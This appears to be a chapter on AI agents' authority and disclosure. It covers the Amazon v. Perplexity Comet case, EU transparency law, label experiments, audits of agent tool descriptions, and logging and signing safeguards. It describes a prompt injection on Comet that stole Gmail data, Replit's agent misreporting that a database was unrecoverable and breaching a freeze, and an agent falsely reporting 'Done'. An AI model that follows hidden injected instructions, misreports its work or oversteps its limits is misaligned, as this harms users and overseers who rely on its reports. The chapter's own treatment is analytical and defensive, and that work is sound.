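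## Perplexity's Comet on Amazon: an agent that looks like a browser

When an agent buys something or sends a message, the people it deals with also have to decide how to treat it. They may need to know whether they are dealing with a person or a program, and whom the program is acting for. People can know one of these without knowing the other, as when Giacomelli, the BMW owner in Toronto, knew that "Quinn" represented the dealership but not that Quinn was a chatbot.

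Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, have been fighting since 2025 over Perplexity's web browser, Comet. Comet's assistant can shop on Amazon for its user, and Amazon wants it to identify itself or stay away. In August 2026 the dispute led to the first federal appeals ruling on how the main US anti-hacking law applies to AI agents.

### What Amazon's servers see

People can use Comet by hand like any other browser, or they can tell its assistant what to buy. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the browser runs on the customer's own computer, and the assistant sends screenshots of the Amazon page to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for the next step, such as clicking a button, and the browser carries them out.

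Only the browser communicates with Amazon. Its requests come from the customer's computer and, once she has logged in, from her account. To Amazon, they look much the same as if she had clicked the buttons herself.

A browser also sends each site a *user-agent string*, a line of text that names the software making the request. Comet sends Chrome's string instead of one of its own. In its complaint, Amazon accuses Perplexity of false identification and says the agent "covertly poses as a human customer" (quoted in Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*).

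Browsers have long used each other's names in the user-agent string, the text that identifies a browser to a site. Many sites switch off features for browsers they don't recognise, often by mistake, so new browsers imitate established ones. Chrome's string includes "Mozilla" and "Safari". Vivaldi and Brave, which use the same open-source code as Chrome and Comet, send Chrome's string much of the time. Six of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index also identified themselves to sites as ordinary Chrome browsers.

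The user-agent string also identifies only the software, and Amazon most wants to know who is operating it. If Comet sent its own name, Amazon still couldn't tell whether the customer or the assistant was clicking, and blocking that name would shut out people who use Comet by hand. Perplexity would have to mark the assistant's visits separately.

### From a demand to an injunction

Most of the early history comes from Amazon's side, in its lawyer's letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025). In November 2024, a Perplexity feature called "Buy with Pro" was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon objected, partly because those customers could have trouble returning products. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep its agents out of the store unless the companies reached terms.

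Buy with Pro used Perplexity's own account to buy goods for other people. When Comet places an order, Amazon can see whose account is being used, but not whether that person is doing the shopping.

Amazon says it first noticed Comet's agent in its store shortly before early August 2025. It asked Perplexity to identify the agent, Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked the agent. According to the letter, Perplexity released a new version of Comet within 24 hours to get around the block. If that is accurate, it weakens the innocent explanation for the Chrome string, which is that Perplexity copied it so that pages would load properly.

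The letter, dated 31 October, gave Perplexity until 3 November to identify the agent and stop evading Amazon's blocks. Amazon sued on 4 November. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on a person's behalf.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in Northern California, granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept Comet's agent out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She thought Amazon was likely to win but called it a close question. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

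### Who "accesses" the site

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which prohibits intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation. It is a criminal statute, but companies can also sue under it. Amazon had to show that Perplexity itself had accessed Amazon's computers.

On 4 August a panel of three Ninth Circuit judges concluded that Amazon probably couldn't show that Perplexity had accessed its site, and vacated the injunction. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges also rejected the argument that Perplexity was using the assistant to get in, because the customer accesses the site, with the assistant's help. The assistant couldn't be the intruder either, since the statute applies to people and companies. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as calling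 the assistant "a tool, not a person". Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

Amazon's strongest precedent was a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision against Power Ventures, a company that had kept accessing Facebook's computers after Facebook blocked it and sent it a letter. Amazon had also tried to block Comet and sent Perplexity a letter. But the panel distinguished the earlier case, reasoning that Comet's users, not Perplexity, were accessing the site.

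The judges also worried that if Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, those users might have committed a crime by helping it. Courts are supposed to resolve ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, and it would be harsh to make people criminals for asking their browser to buy something. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

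#### How much depends on the wiring

At the hearing, Amazon's lawyer argued that if someone cut the connection between Perplexity and the customer's computer, the shopping would stop, so the customer couldn't be the only one accessing the site. Educated Guesswork replies that this only reflects where Perplexity chose to run its model. A smaller model on the customer's own computer would keep shopping without the connection, and Amazon would probably object just as much.

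The same post makes a point against Perplexity. A browser maker could send commands to customers' browsers without any request from them, and Amazon would still see traffic from the customers' computers. It would be strange to say those customers were in charge, so the origin of the traffic is a rather poor guide to who is responsible for it.

Even so, Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit. An agent running on a customer's laptop could carry different legal risks from one running on a company's server, even if both made the same purchase for her. Buy with Pro would also have been harder to describe as the customer's own visit because it used accounts that Perplexity controlled.

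#### What the court left open

The panel decided only that, based on the evidence so far, Amazon was unlikely to win on its two computer-access claims. It expressly declined to set general legal rules for AI agents or to say whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort (civil wrongs other than breach of contract). Wilson Sonsini mentions interference with Amazon's property or business relationships as possible claims.

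The court also noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, written before the appeal ruling, notes that Amazon's rules on agents are addressed to users who deploy one, not to companies such as Perplexity. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. The ruling protects Perplexity by treating the visit as the customer's, but a customer who thinks of Comet as just a browser may not realise that its assistant could put her in breach of Amazon's terms.

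### Back in the district court

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, according to FindLaw. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to bar Comet, leaving the August ruling in place.

Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the district court on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The appeal depended partly on what those servers do, so the accusation could matter a great deal if Amazon proves it. Constantin also reports that Amazon is now relying on contract law instead of hacking law. The case appears to be undecided.

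The evening before Amazon filed, it had started blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating terms "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta said in its launch announcement that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Meta had refused to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon reportedly plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

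### Should agents have to identify themselves?

Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that its agent acts no differently from a person visiting Amazon with a web browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). On this view, anyone allowed to shop on Amazon is also allowed to have software do it for them. The digital-rights group EFF supported Perplexity in court and says the judges credited its brief with describing the system most clearly.

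Educated Guesswork defends a broader version of this view. "User agent" is an old name for a browser, reflecting the idea that a browser works for the user rather than the site. People already use browsers to block ads, translate pages or read text aloud without asking the site's permission. If a site can require software to identify itself and then sue the makers of software it dislikes, it could do the same to browsers that block ads.

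Identification also makes an agent easier to block. Perplexity has good reason to fear this, because Amazon blocked Comet soon after learning to recognise it. Amazon also has a commercial motive to block agents, since it charges sellers for prominent positions in its search results and an agent looking for the cheapest batteries can ignore those positions.

Amazon responds that a business is entitled to know about automated visitors and refuse them. In a public statement, it compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it says operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. The comparison fits Buy with Pro fairly well. Comet is closer to a relative who uses the customer's login to shop for her, though a shop might reasonably object to that too.

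Amazon also has a security argument. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or image, and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. The browser company Brave demonstrated one on Comet. When a user asked for a summary of a Reddit page, instructions hidden there let the attacker take over the user's Perplexity account and steal email from Gmail. On Amazon, a dishonest seller could hide instructions in a product photo. If Amazon knew which sessions involved agents, it could ask those customers to confirm unusual orders. Educated Guesswork doubts that this risk alone explains the lawsuit, because ordinary browsers have serious security flaws too.

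Requiring agents to identify themselves would do little to stop deliberately malicious ones, since any program can copy Chrome's user-agent string. (Signed requests, which a site can verify, would be harder to fake.) The requirement could still help Amazon protect customers when someone tricks an agent that does identify itself.

That benefit doesn't depend on letting Amazon turn agents away. A law could require agents to identify themselves while limiting the reasons for which a large shop may refuse them. Someone would have to decide which reasons were good enough, and small shops might reasonably want more freedom to refuse agents than Amazon gets. Without some such limit, though, an agent that identifies itself risks losing access that a disguised one keeps.

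### A lawful visit can still mislead

The Ninth Circuit treats the customer as the legal visitor when Comet shops on Amazon, but she may be in another room and see none of what Amazon shows her. In its letter, Amazon complained that customers who shop this way may miss important product information and the option to add an item to a delivery already on its way. A seller who sees an order from an apparently ordinary Chrome user may assume that the buyer read the battery warning, when she may have given Comet one instruction and read nothing.

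This matters more for people with fewer resources than Amazon, which could trace Comet's activity and develop ways to block it. A small shop probably can't do that, and somebody who receives an email has even less information. If OpenClaw had sent the Virginia Tech students' emails to a real professor, the professor would have had no reason to suspect that the students had never read them.

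## What users should be told about an agent's authority

With a label on those emails, the professor would have known that software had sent them. The students needed to know before then that OpenClaw would send the message without showing it to them. European Union law has required something close to the professor's label since August 2026, but it does much less for the students. A label or an advance warning would help only if people read it and acted on it, and experiments on AI labels and warnings give mixed results on both points.

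### What labels and warnings change

A simple label can change how much people say they trust a product. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 German-speaking adults invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some had no label, and others had a traffic-light label rating their trustworthiness as low, intermediate or high. People's trust in the products, acceptance of them and intention to use them all rose steadily from red to green. Adding an advertising slogan made no difference to trust.

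Participants trusted the green light even though they hadn't read how the seven EU criteria for trustworthy AI that each colour summed up were combined into a score. No formula existed, and Pfeuffer had assigned the colours at random. Participants had no real fridge to buy or check, so the study measures attitudes, not behaviour. They also rated unlabelled products about the same as yellow ones. If people treat other missing information the same way, a company can't expect users to be wary just because a product page doesn't mention deleting files.

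Telling users that AI is involved can raise their trust in one setting and lower it in another. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 60 high-school students in Henan, China, as they looked at replies from social-media bots and at news posts with AI-generated pictures. One group saw no labels, another saw short ones such as "Image is AI-generated", and a third saw longer ones that mentioned the technology. The short label raised students' trust in the bots and their willingness to interact with them (regression coefficients of 0.65 and 0.84), but it lowered their trust in the news posts. The longer label on the news posts reduced students' intention to share them (−0.53), perhaps because it also told them to be careful.

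The students spent less time on the bot material when the label was longer, averaging 1.7 seconds with no label, 1.3 with the short label and 1.2 with the longer one. On the news posts, they looked at the short label for longer than the long one, but Chen and colleagues divided viewing time by screen area, which may favour a short label. Only 54 students, split among three groups, returned usable questionnaires, so all of these estimates are rough.

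In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues measured the decisions of 184 people on 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a suggested answer labeled with the system's confidence (high, medium or low) and could change their own answer. The researchers had scripted the "AI" to be right on half of the puzzles. The label was accurate on eight puzzles (high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one), reversed on seven, and medium on five.

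| Result | Accurate confidence label | Misleading confidence label |
|---|---|---|
| Change in correct answers after seeing the advice | +20 points | +2 points |
| Cases of appropriate reliance | 47% | 25% |
| Average rating of the advice's usefulness, from 1 to 4 | 2.21 | 2.09 |

People who started with a wrong answer adopted a right suggestion more often than not if it was labeled "high", but mostly rejected one labeled "low". Wrong suggestions also led more people to abandon a right answer when the system appeared confident. Yet participants found the advice almost as useful with misleading labels as with accurate ones, so a company might not learn from customer ratings that its labels were wrong. Because every suggestion carried a label, the study can't show how people would have done without labels.

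A warning about a system's aims can also affect what people believe. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 people in the United States talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. When participants read a short message that ChatGPT was biased against their party, its persuasive effect fell by 28% and they argued back more. But ChatGPT was correcting their misconceptions, so the warning helped people keep them. By contrast, the warning and labels in the e-book experiment had no clear effect on what people chose. General warnings of bias may make people resist whatever a chatbot tells them, which helps only when the chatbot is misleading them.

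None of these experiments tested a notice about what an agent is allowed to do, such as send an email. They still give some reason to keep such a notice short and put it beside the decision it concerns, and a stronger reason to make it accurate.

### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems for direct interaction with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The only grace period, which ran until 2 December, covered the marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

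In guidelines published in July, the European Commission (2026) says that one prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough to tell users they are dealing with an AI. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is a technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs". The Commission also considers the word "assistant" too ambiguous.

The European Commission says the duty is meant to help people calibrate their trust and avoid relying too much on AI. But the basic notice only has to disclose that the other party isn't human. The sentence "You are interacting with an AI system" could be enough both for an assistant that only summarises email and for one that can send and delete email and make payments. A user could read that notice and still not know whether the assistant can email her boss.

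The European Commission says agents must disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for. They should also identify themselves again to the user at key steps, such as when she authorises something. In one of its examples, an agent sends an email with an AI label at the top. The duty to disclose doesn't apply if the user properly reviews the draft and sends it herself. The professor might therefore receive the same email with or without a label, depending on whether the student had reviewed and sent it herself.

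Communication between machines that isn't meant to reach a person also falls outside the duty, so Article 50 probably wouldn't make Comet identify itself to Amazon's servers. A court could also conclude that the guidelines go beyond the Act by requiring disclosure of whom an agent acts for. In a comment on an earlier draft, Conventus Law pointed out that the AI Act never uses the word "agent", and that the Commission had considered adding the concept by amendment but decided against it.

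Article 13 of the Act comes closer to requiring a description of what a system does. Providers must supply instructions covering the system's intended purpose, accuracy, limitations, risks, human oversight and logging, according to the European Commission's *Article 13*. But this applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and the instructions go to the organisation using the system, so an applicant wouldn't necessarily see them.

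The EU AI Act's *Article 13* isn't in force yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July and delayed its high-risk rules. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls this delay the regulation's most consequential change. Article 13 now takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. An ordinary email assistant would probably fall into neither group.

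General consumer law may require companies to disclose some of an agent's powers. EU traders must describe a service's main characteristics before a consumer is bound by a contract, and the European Commission notes that these can include its AI functions. The power to send email in a customer's name seems important enough to qualify. In the United States, the FTC could treat failure to disclose that power as a deceptive omission. State laws such as California's AB 489 and Nevada's AB 406 can stop a chatbot from posing as a psychiatrist, but they don't require a company to disclose that its assistant can cancel a patient's appointment.

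### A statement of authority

The statement below combines points from the earlier cases and is not a legal standard. It answers seven questions about a hypothetical assistant that handles email and a calendar for someone at a small company.

| Question | Answer for this assistant | When the user needs it |
|---|---|---|
| What can it do? | It can read, draft, send and archive email, and create, move and cancel meetings. It can't permanently delete email or change passwords. | At purchase and when connecting the mailbox |
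| When does it ask first? | It asks before it emails anyone outside the company or changes a meeting with them. It shows the full text and the recipients. If you don't answer, it does nothing. | When connecting the mailbox |
| What are its spending and data limits? | It has no access to a payment card. Its instructions forbid it to accept prices or place orders by email. It can read the past 12 months of one mailbox. The provider keeps message text for 30 days. | When connecting the mailbox |
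| Whose interests does it serve? | It follows your instructions. Two hotel companies pay the provider for bookings, and the assistant marks their hotels. | At purchase and beside each marked hotel |
| Can you undo its actions? | You can restore archived email and move meetings back. You can cancel an email for 60 seconds, but can't recall it after that. | Before it sends an email |
| How do you stop it? | "Stop" ends the current task and cancels waiting messages. Disconnecting it in your mailbox settings ends its access. | When connecting the mailbox, and on screen during every task |
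| Who answers for errors? | The provider, at a named address, investigates reports within two working days. Other people may still hold you to what the assistant wrote. | At purchase and after an error |

The first answer uses plain verbs because "manages your inbox" could mean anything from sorting email to deleting it. It also lists what the assistant can't do. A company should reserve "can't" for actions that the software blocks. Jason Lemkin's freeze on Replit, for example, wouldn't have qualified because the software didn't enforce it. The invented assistant can't pay by card because it has no access to one, but nothing prevents it from writing "we accept your quote", so the statement describes that limit as an instruction.

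An assistant without access to a payment card can still cost its user money. If it accepts a caterer's quote, the caterer may reasonably believe that the user has agreed, and the user may then have to dispute whether the assistant had apparent authority to accept. A spending limit should therefore cover promises as well as payments.

How much control an approval step gives the user depends on what she sees and what happens if she doesn't answer. A promise to "ask before sending" would be worth little if the assistant showed only the subject line, or sent the message anyway after ten minutes without a reply.

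A vague notice about "partners" is unlikely to help users work out whose interests an agent serves. The FTC's proposed policy on steering would require companies to disclose some hidden objectives, but users also need to know which suggestions those objectives affect. If the assistant marks two hotels as paid suggestions, a user can be sceptical of those two without distrusting its advice about train times. Many people may choose a marked hotel anyway, as in the e-book experiment, but they can at least take the payment into account.

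The answer about undoing actions should distinguish between restoring a record and reversing the effects of the action. The user can move a meeting back to Thursday, but six colleagues may already have changed their plans. The provider should test this information and show it as fixed text, because a user who asks the agent after something has gone wrong may get a wrong answer, as Lemkin did.

Users should also be told how to stop an agent, because closing a chat window may not end a task running on the provider's servers. Some products in the AI Agent Index had no documented way for users to stop them.

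A provider can promise to investigate an error, but it can't decide alone who is legally liable. Air Canada, for example, tried to distance itself from its chatbot and failed. If a bank or an employer offers the assistant under its own name, the statement should name that organisation as well. According to TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say*, people may give more weight to a chatbot that appears to speak for such an organisation, so they need to know whether the organisation takes responsibility for the answers.

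Some of this overlaps with existing documents and proposals. Article 13's instructions also cover limitations and human oversight, but they are mainly meant to help an organisation use a system properly. The AI Agent Index is useful to researchers, but its entries are far too long for a permission screen. The European Commission suggests in a footnote that digital identity wallets could store electronic proof of an agent's identity and authorisations. Such proof could help the caterer, who never sees the statement shown to the user, check whether the assistant may place an order.

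#### From the shop to the send button

Few people would read all seven answers at once, and they don't need to. A buyer is deciding whether she wants software that can act for her, so the product page could call it an "email assistant that drafts and sends". That is only slightly longer than the usual name, and the word "sends", unlike Tesla's "(Supervised)", describes what the product does.

The assistant gets its authority when the user connects her mailbox. At that point she should be able to let it draft emails but not send them. If she can only allow everything or abandon the product she has just paid for, an accurate list of permissions doesn't give her much control.

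Suppose she allows both, then asks the assistant to move Thursday's meetings to Friday and let everyone know. The assistant moves four meetings with colleagues and lists the changes afterwards. For the fifth, with a client, it first shows her the new time, the address and the message, and tells her she can cancel the email for 60 seconds after sending. She sees that the assistant has blamed the change on an illness she doesn't have, and deletes that sentence. A general warning at purchase that "AI can make mistakes" would have been true but wouldn't have shown her that sentence.

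### Fatigue, updates and secrecy

People stop reading notices that appear too often. The European Commission calls this "banner blindness" and asks companies to keep disclosures proportionate. But it also thinks periodic reminders are probably necessary where people need to stay aware of what an agent is doing and keep control of it.

Suppose the invented assistant takes 50 actions a day, three of which affect people outside the company. If it asked about every action, the user would get 250 requests in a five-day week and would probably start approving them without looking. If it asked only about the external ones, she would get 15, but the assistant could send a confidential file to the wrong colleague without asking. She could also pre-approve routine messages to a regular client, but then nobody would check those messages for mistakes.

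When possible, making a mistake reversible is better than warning about it. Delaying an email by 60 seconds gives some protection to a user who approved it without reading it, if she notices the mistake in time. Keeping the assistant out of the payroll folder by default protects her even if she never reads anything. Permanent notices, such as the disclaimer in every Character.AI chat, are easy to include but look the same whether or not the next message is harmless.

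Products also change, so a statement that was accurate at purchase may be wrong a month later. This is worrying because people in the confidence-label experiment kept acting on misleading labels. The provider could generate the list of actions from the software's actual permissions and date it. If an update adds a power, the provider should keep it turned off until the user accepts it. That way, the user only needs to read one new line, such as "can now accept invitations", instead of rereading the whole statement.

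A new model that behaves differently under the same permissions is harder to deal with. It might make promises to clients more readily than the old one, although both could send the same emails. A statement of authority covers what the assistant may do but not how well it will do it, so the provider would have to test the new model and tell users separately about any change that matters.

Companies may also object that the statement would reveal commercial secrets. Most of the statement wouldn't, since any customer can find out whether an assistant sends email by asking it to send one. The provider can disclose that two hotel companies pay it and still keep the rates, the system prompt and the model's name private.

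The security objection is stronger. If a public page explains that the assistant never asks before emailing colleagues, an attacker who hides instructions in an incoming message knows to make the assistant email a colleague. The provider could keep its fraud-detection thresholds private and show the exact approval rules only to account holders, but attackers can also open accounts and learn the rules by testing them. If letting the assistant email colleagues without asking is safe only while the rule is secret, the provider should change the rule.

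## How an agent's authority can be checked

The company that sells an assistant would usually write the assistant's statement of authority. It wants the product to sound safe, and it can also make honest mistakes, such as when a programmer adds a feature and nobody updates the product page. The assistant's account of itself can also be wrong. Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that he couldn't recover his database when he could. Users need evidence besides the company's description and the assistant's account.

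### When nobody checks the label

App stores have relied on sellers' own statements for years. In December 2020 Apple began showing a privacy label for each app, in which the developer lists the data the app collects and why. Apple said it did not verify the answers. *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) ran 5,102 iPhone apps and compared the data they sent over the internet with their labels. The label was wrong for 3,423 of the apps (67%), usually because it left out some data or its purpose. The study had selected apps of particular interest, such as those whose labels conflicted with their own privacy policies, so the share among all apps was probably lower.

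Some of the developers probably didn't know what their own apps were doing. Apps often include code from advertising and analytics companies, which publish guides to filling in the label. Xiao and colleagues read 18 of these guides and found 14 of them incomplete, wrong or vague. One company's code collected precise locations from 76 apps, but its guide didn't tell developers to declare this.

Later audits of other apps had similar results. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites an audit that found 81% of nearly 5,000 Android apps misrepresented their data practices. *AVP-Inspect* (2026) reports violations in 188 of the 247 Apple Vision Pro apps that sent any data during the test.

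### Agent tools and their descriptions

Many agents get their powers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. A program called an MCP server offers the tools, each with a description in plain language. The model chooses a tool by its description and can't see the code behind it, so a wrong description can mislead the agent as well as its user. Agents can also load *skills*, folders of instructions and scripts for a particular job.

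Four studies from 2026 looked for such errors. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues) examined tools. *SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues), *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues) and *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues) examined skills.

| Study | What it compared | Sample | Mismatches |
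|---|---|---|---|
| Shi, Zhang and colleagues | A tool's description and its code | 19,200 tools on 2,214 MCP servers | 9.9% of tools; 35% of servers had at least one |
| Meng and colleagues | What a skill claims to do and what it does | 633 skills: the 500 most downloaded on ClawHub, a marketplace, and 133 from an earlier study, Skill-Inject | 50% |
| Fan and colleagues | A skill's documents, code and technical requirements | 575 skills | 67% of skills from GitHub, 64% from a benchmark |
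| Pandey and colleagues | The tools a skill lists and what its files could do | 770 skills that listed any tools, out of 6,309 | 59% listed too little |

These rates aren't directly comparable, partly because a skill contains more that can be wrong than a single tool does. Two of the rates also depend on language models to spot the mismatches. *Beyond Maliciousness* has five authors, three of whom work for the company that makes the scanner used in the study, and nobody outside that company has evaluated the scanner.

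Shi, Zhang and colleagues checked 400 of their scanner's results by hand. They found that 8 of 200 flagged tools had accurate descriptions and 5 of 200 cleared tools had inaccurate ones. The scanner had cleared about 15,100 tools in total. If 2.5% of those were wrongly cleared, it missed nearly 380 inaccurate descriptions, and the true rate among the tools it could assess would be about 13%, compared with the 11% it found.

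Many of the mismatches are mundane. The most common kind, found in 35% of the inaccurate tools, was a description of something the code didn't do. For example, one tool described as giving weather forecasts looked up exchange rates. About a quarter of the inaccurate tools had side effects that the description left out, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. Fan and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent uses a faulty skill. Depending on the model, agents failed because of the fault in 12% to 30% of runs. They often worked around it, so the number of mismatches is a poor measure of harm.

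The figure for skills that listed too little needs some explanation. A skill's author can list tools that the agent may use without asking the user first, but the list doesn't stop the agent from using others. If the author leaves a tool off, the agent usually still has to ask. The 39% of lists that included unnecessary tools may be worse, because they removed approval prompts for no good reason. (Some lists did both.)

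Researchers had found the opposite habit on phones and in web browsers, where developers mostly requested more permissions than they needed. Those systems blocked anything a developer hadn't requested, so an app with too short a list would stop working. A skill with too short a list still works because software doesn't enforce the list. Enforcement would give skill developers a reason to make their lists complete, though they might then ask for too much.

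### Comparing three lists

Suppose a company describes its email assistant as a tool for reading and drafting. The mailbox settings also let it send and delete email, and after a month the log shows that it has read, drafted and sent. Let $D$ be its declared role, $G$ its granted authority and $E$ its exercised authority:

$$D = \{\text{read, draft}\}$$
$$G = \{\text{read, draft, send, delete}\}$$
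$$E = \{\text{read, draft, send}\}$$

The notation $A \setminus B$ means everything in $A$ that isn't in $B$.

| Gap | Contents | Meaning | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $G \setminus D$ | send, delete | Powers missing from the description | Compare the description with the permissions before first use |
| $G \setminus E$ | delete | Unused power | Compare the permissions with the log after a period of use |
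| $E \setminus D$ | send | Breach of the declared role | Compare the log with the description |
| $E \setminus G$ | nothing | No action beyond the permissions | Compare the log with the permissions |

The assistant broke its declared role without exceeding its permissions. Security software that only looked for forbidden actions would have raised no alarm.

The assistant's record of never deleting anything is weaker evidence than it seems that the user can safely leave it the power to do so. If the assistant deletes an email with probability $p$ at each action, the chance of seeing no deletions in $n$ actions is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. So after 1,000 actions without a deletion, a rate of three per thousand is still just about plausible, and this estimate applies to next month only if the work is similar to last month's. Removing the permission takes a minute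 and prevents the assistant from deleting emails.

The comparison also depends on how finely the lists divide actions. "Send" covers both a one-line reply to a colleague and a payroll file sent to a stranger. It also depends on the source of $G$. In Lemkin's case, the software allowed the agent to delete the database, but his written freeze forbade it. Someone who took $G$ from the software's settings alone would have concluded that the agent had not overstepped.

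### Enforcing and recording authority

#### Permissions outside the model

A language model can't send email by itself. It writes a request, and ordinary software passes that request to the mailbox provider. The provider can check the request against a fixed list, and nothing the model writes will change that list.

Many services limit an email assistant's access with OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many of the screens where users approve an app's access to an account. The user signs in with the mailbox provider and chooses what to allow. The provider then issues a *token*, a piece of data that the assistant must send with each request. The provider rejects any request the token doesn't cover. If the user didn't allow deletion, they can test the limit by asking the assistant to delete a worthless email and checking whether the provider blocks the request.

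A successful block proves only that this route is closed. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes several others. Users often give agents their passwords or run them under their own accounts, so the agent can do whatever the user can. Developers also use long-lived keys that give broad access to anyone who obtains them. Even a tightly restricted agent may come across a forgotten password. Half the skills that Pandey and colleagues scanned appeared able to run system commands, which can open many routes at once.

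#### Approval gates

At an approval gate, the software holds a request, such as an email to be sent, shows it to the user and releases it only after a click. It should save exactly what it displayed and send that copy, because otherwise the text could change after the user approved it. The record then proves that someone using the account approved that particular email.

A person's approval doesn't prove that they read the request. NIST compares approval fatigue to attacks in which criminals keep sending login prompts to someone's phone until they tap "approve". Agents also have more to ask about than they used to. *An Empirical Study of MCP Applications* (2026) cites an analysis in which tools that change something, rather than only look things up, rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

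#### Logs the agent can't edit

The mailbox provider, or other software outside the agent's control, should write the log. Each entry needs the time, the agent, the action, its target and the result. To make tampering visible, the software can chain the entries together:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the new entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous entry's fingerprint, and $H$ is a function that combines the two into a new fingerprint. If someone alters entry 40, its fingerprint and all the later ones change. A provider that gives the latest fingerprint to an outside party every evening therefore can't rewrite an earlier day's entries undetected.

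Such a log would have helped the programmer whose agent reported "Done" after uploading work to the wrong place, because the entry would have shown the destination. But the chain can't reveal an action that nobody recorded, either because it went through another program or because the provider left it out from the start. It also doesn't show whether sending an email was a good idea.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, includes recommendations to retain evidence and secure the systems that monitor agents. The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

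#### Signed web requests

A website that an agent visits usually has no access to these logs, but it can check signed requests itself using RFC 9421, an internet standard published in 2024. The agent's operator creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. For each request, the operator's software uses the secret key to compute a signature from selected parts of the request, such as the site's address and the time. The site then uses the public key to check that the signature matches those parts. If anyone has changed one of them, the check fails.

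An agent can sign its requests cryptographically, and a system called Web Bot Auth checks these signatures against registered keys. At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index that signed its requests this way, Staufer and colleagues report. Web Bot Auth's specifications were still drafts in September 2026, according to the references in *terms.txt* (2026).

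The signature proves that someone with the operator's secret key signed the request. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a simple script can use an authenticated agent identity too, so the signature doesn't prove that an AI model was involved. It also doesn't prove that a customer asked for anything. If Comet's assistant signed its requests, Amazon could recognise it but still wouldn't know how many packs of batteries the customer had wanted.

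#### Signed delegation

To check an agent's authority, a caterer needs a record of what the customer authorised. A service that can identify her, such as her employer's login system, could sign a statement that this assistant may order catering from this firm for up to €300 until Friday at 18:00. The caterer's software would check the signature, then confirm that the agent, firm, amount and time match the statement. An existing standard, RFC 8693, lets a token identify both a user and the agent acting for her. Using such a token is better than giving the agent her password, which makes its actions look like her own.

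An assistant may pass part of the job to a second agent, which may pass some of it to a third. South, in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper on delegating authority to agents, lists this among its use cases. The safe rule is that no agent can pass on more authority than it received:

$$G_1 \supseteq G_2 \supseteq G_3$$

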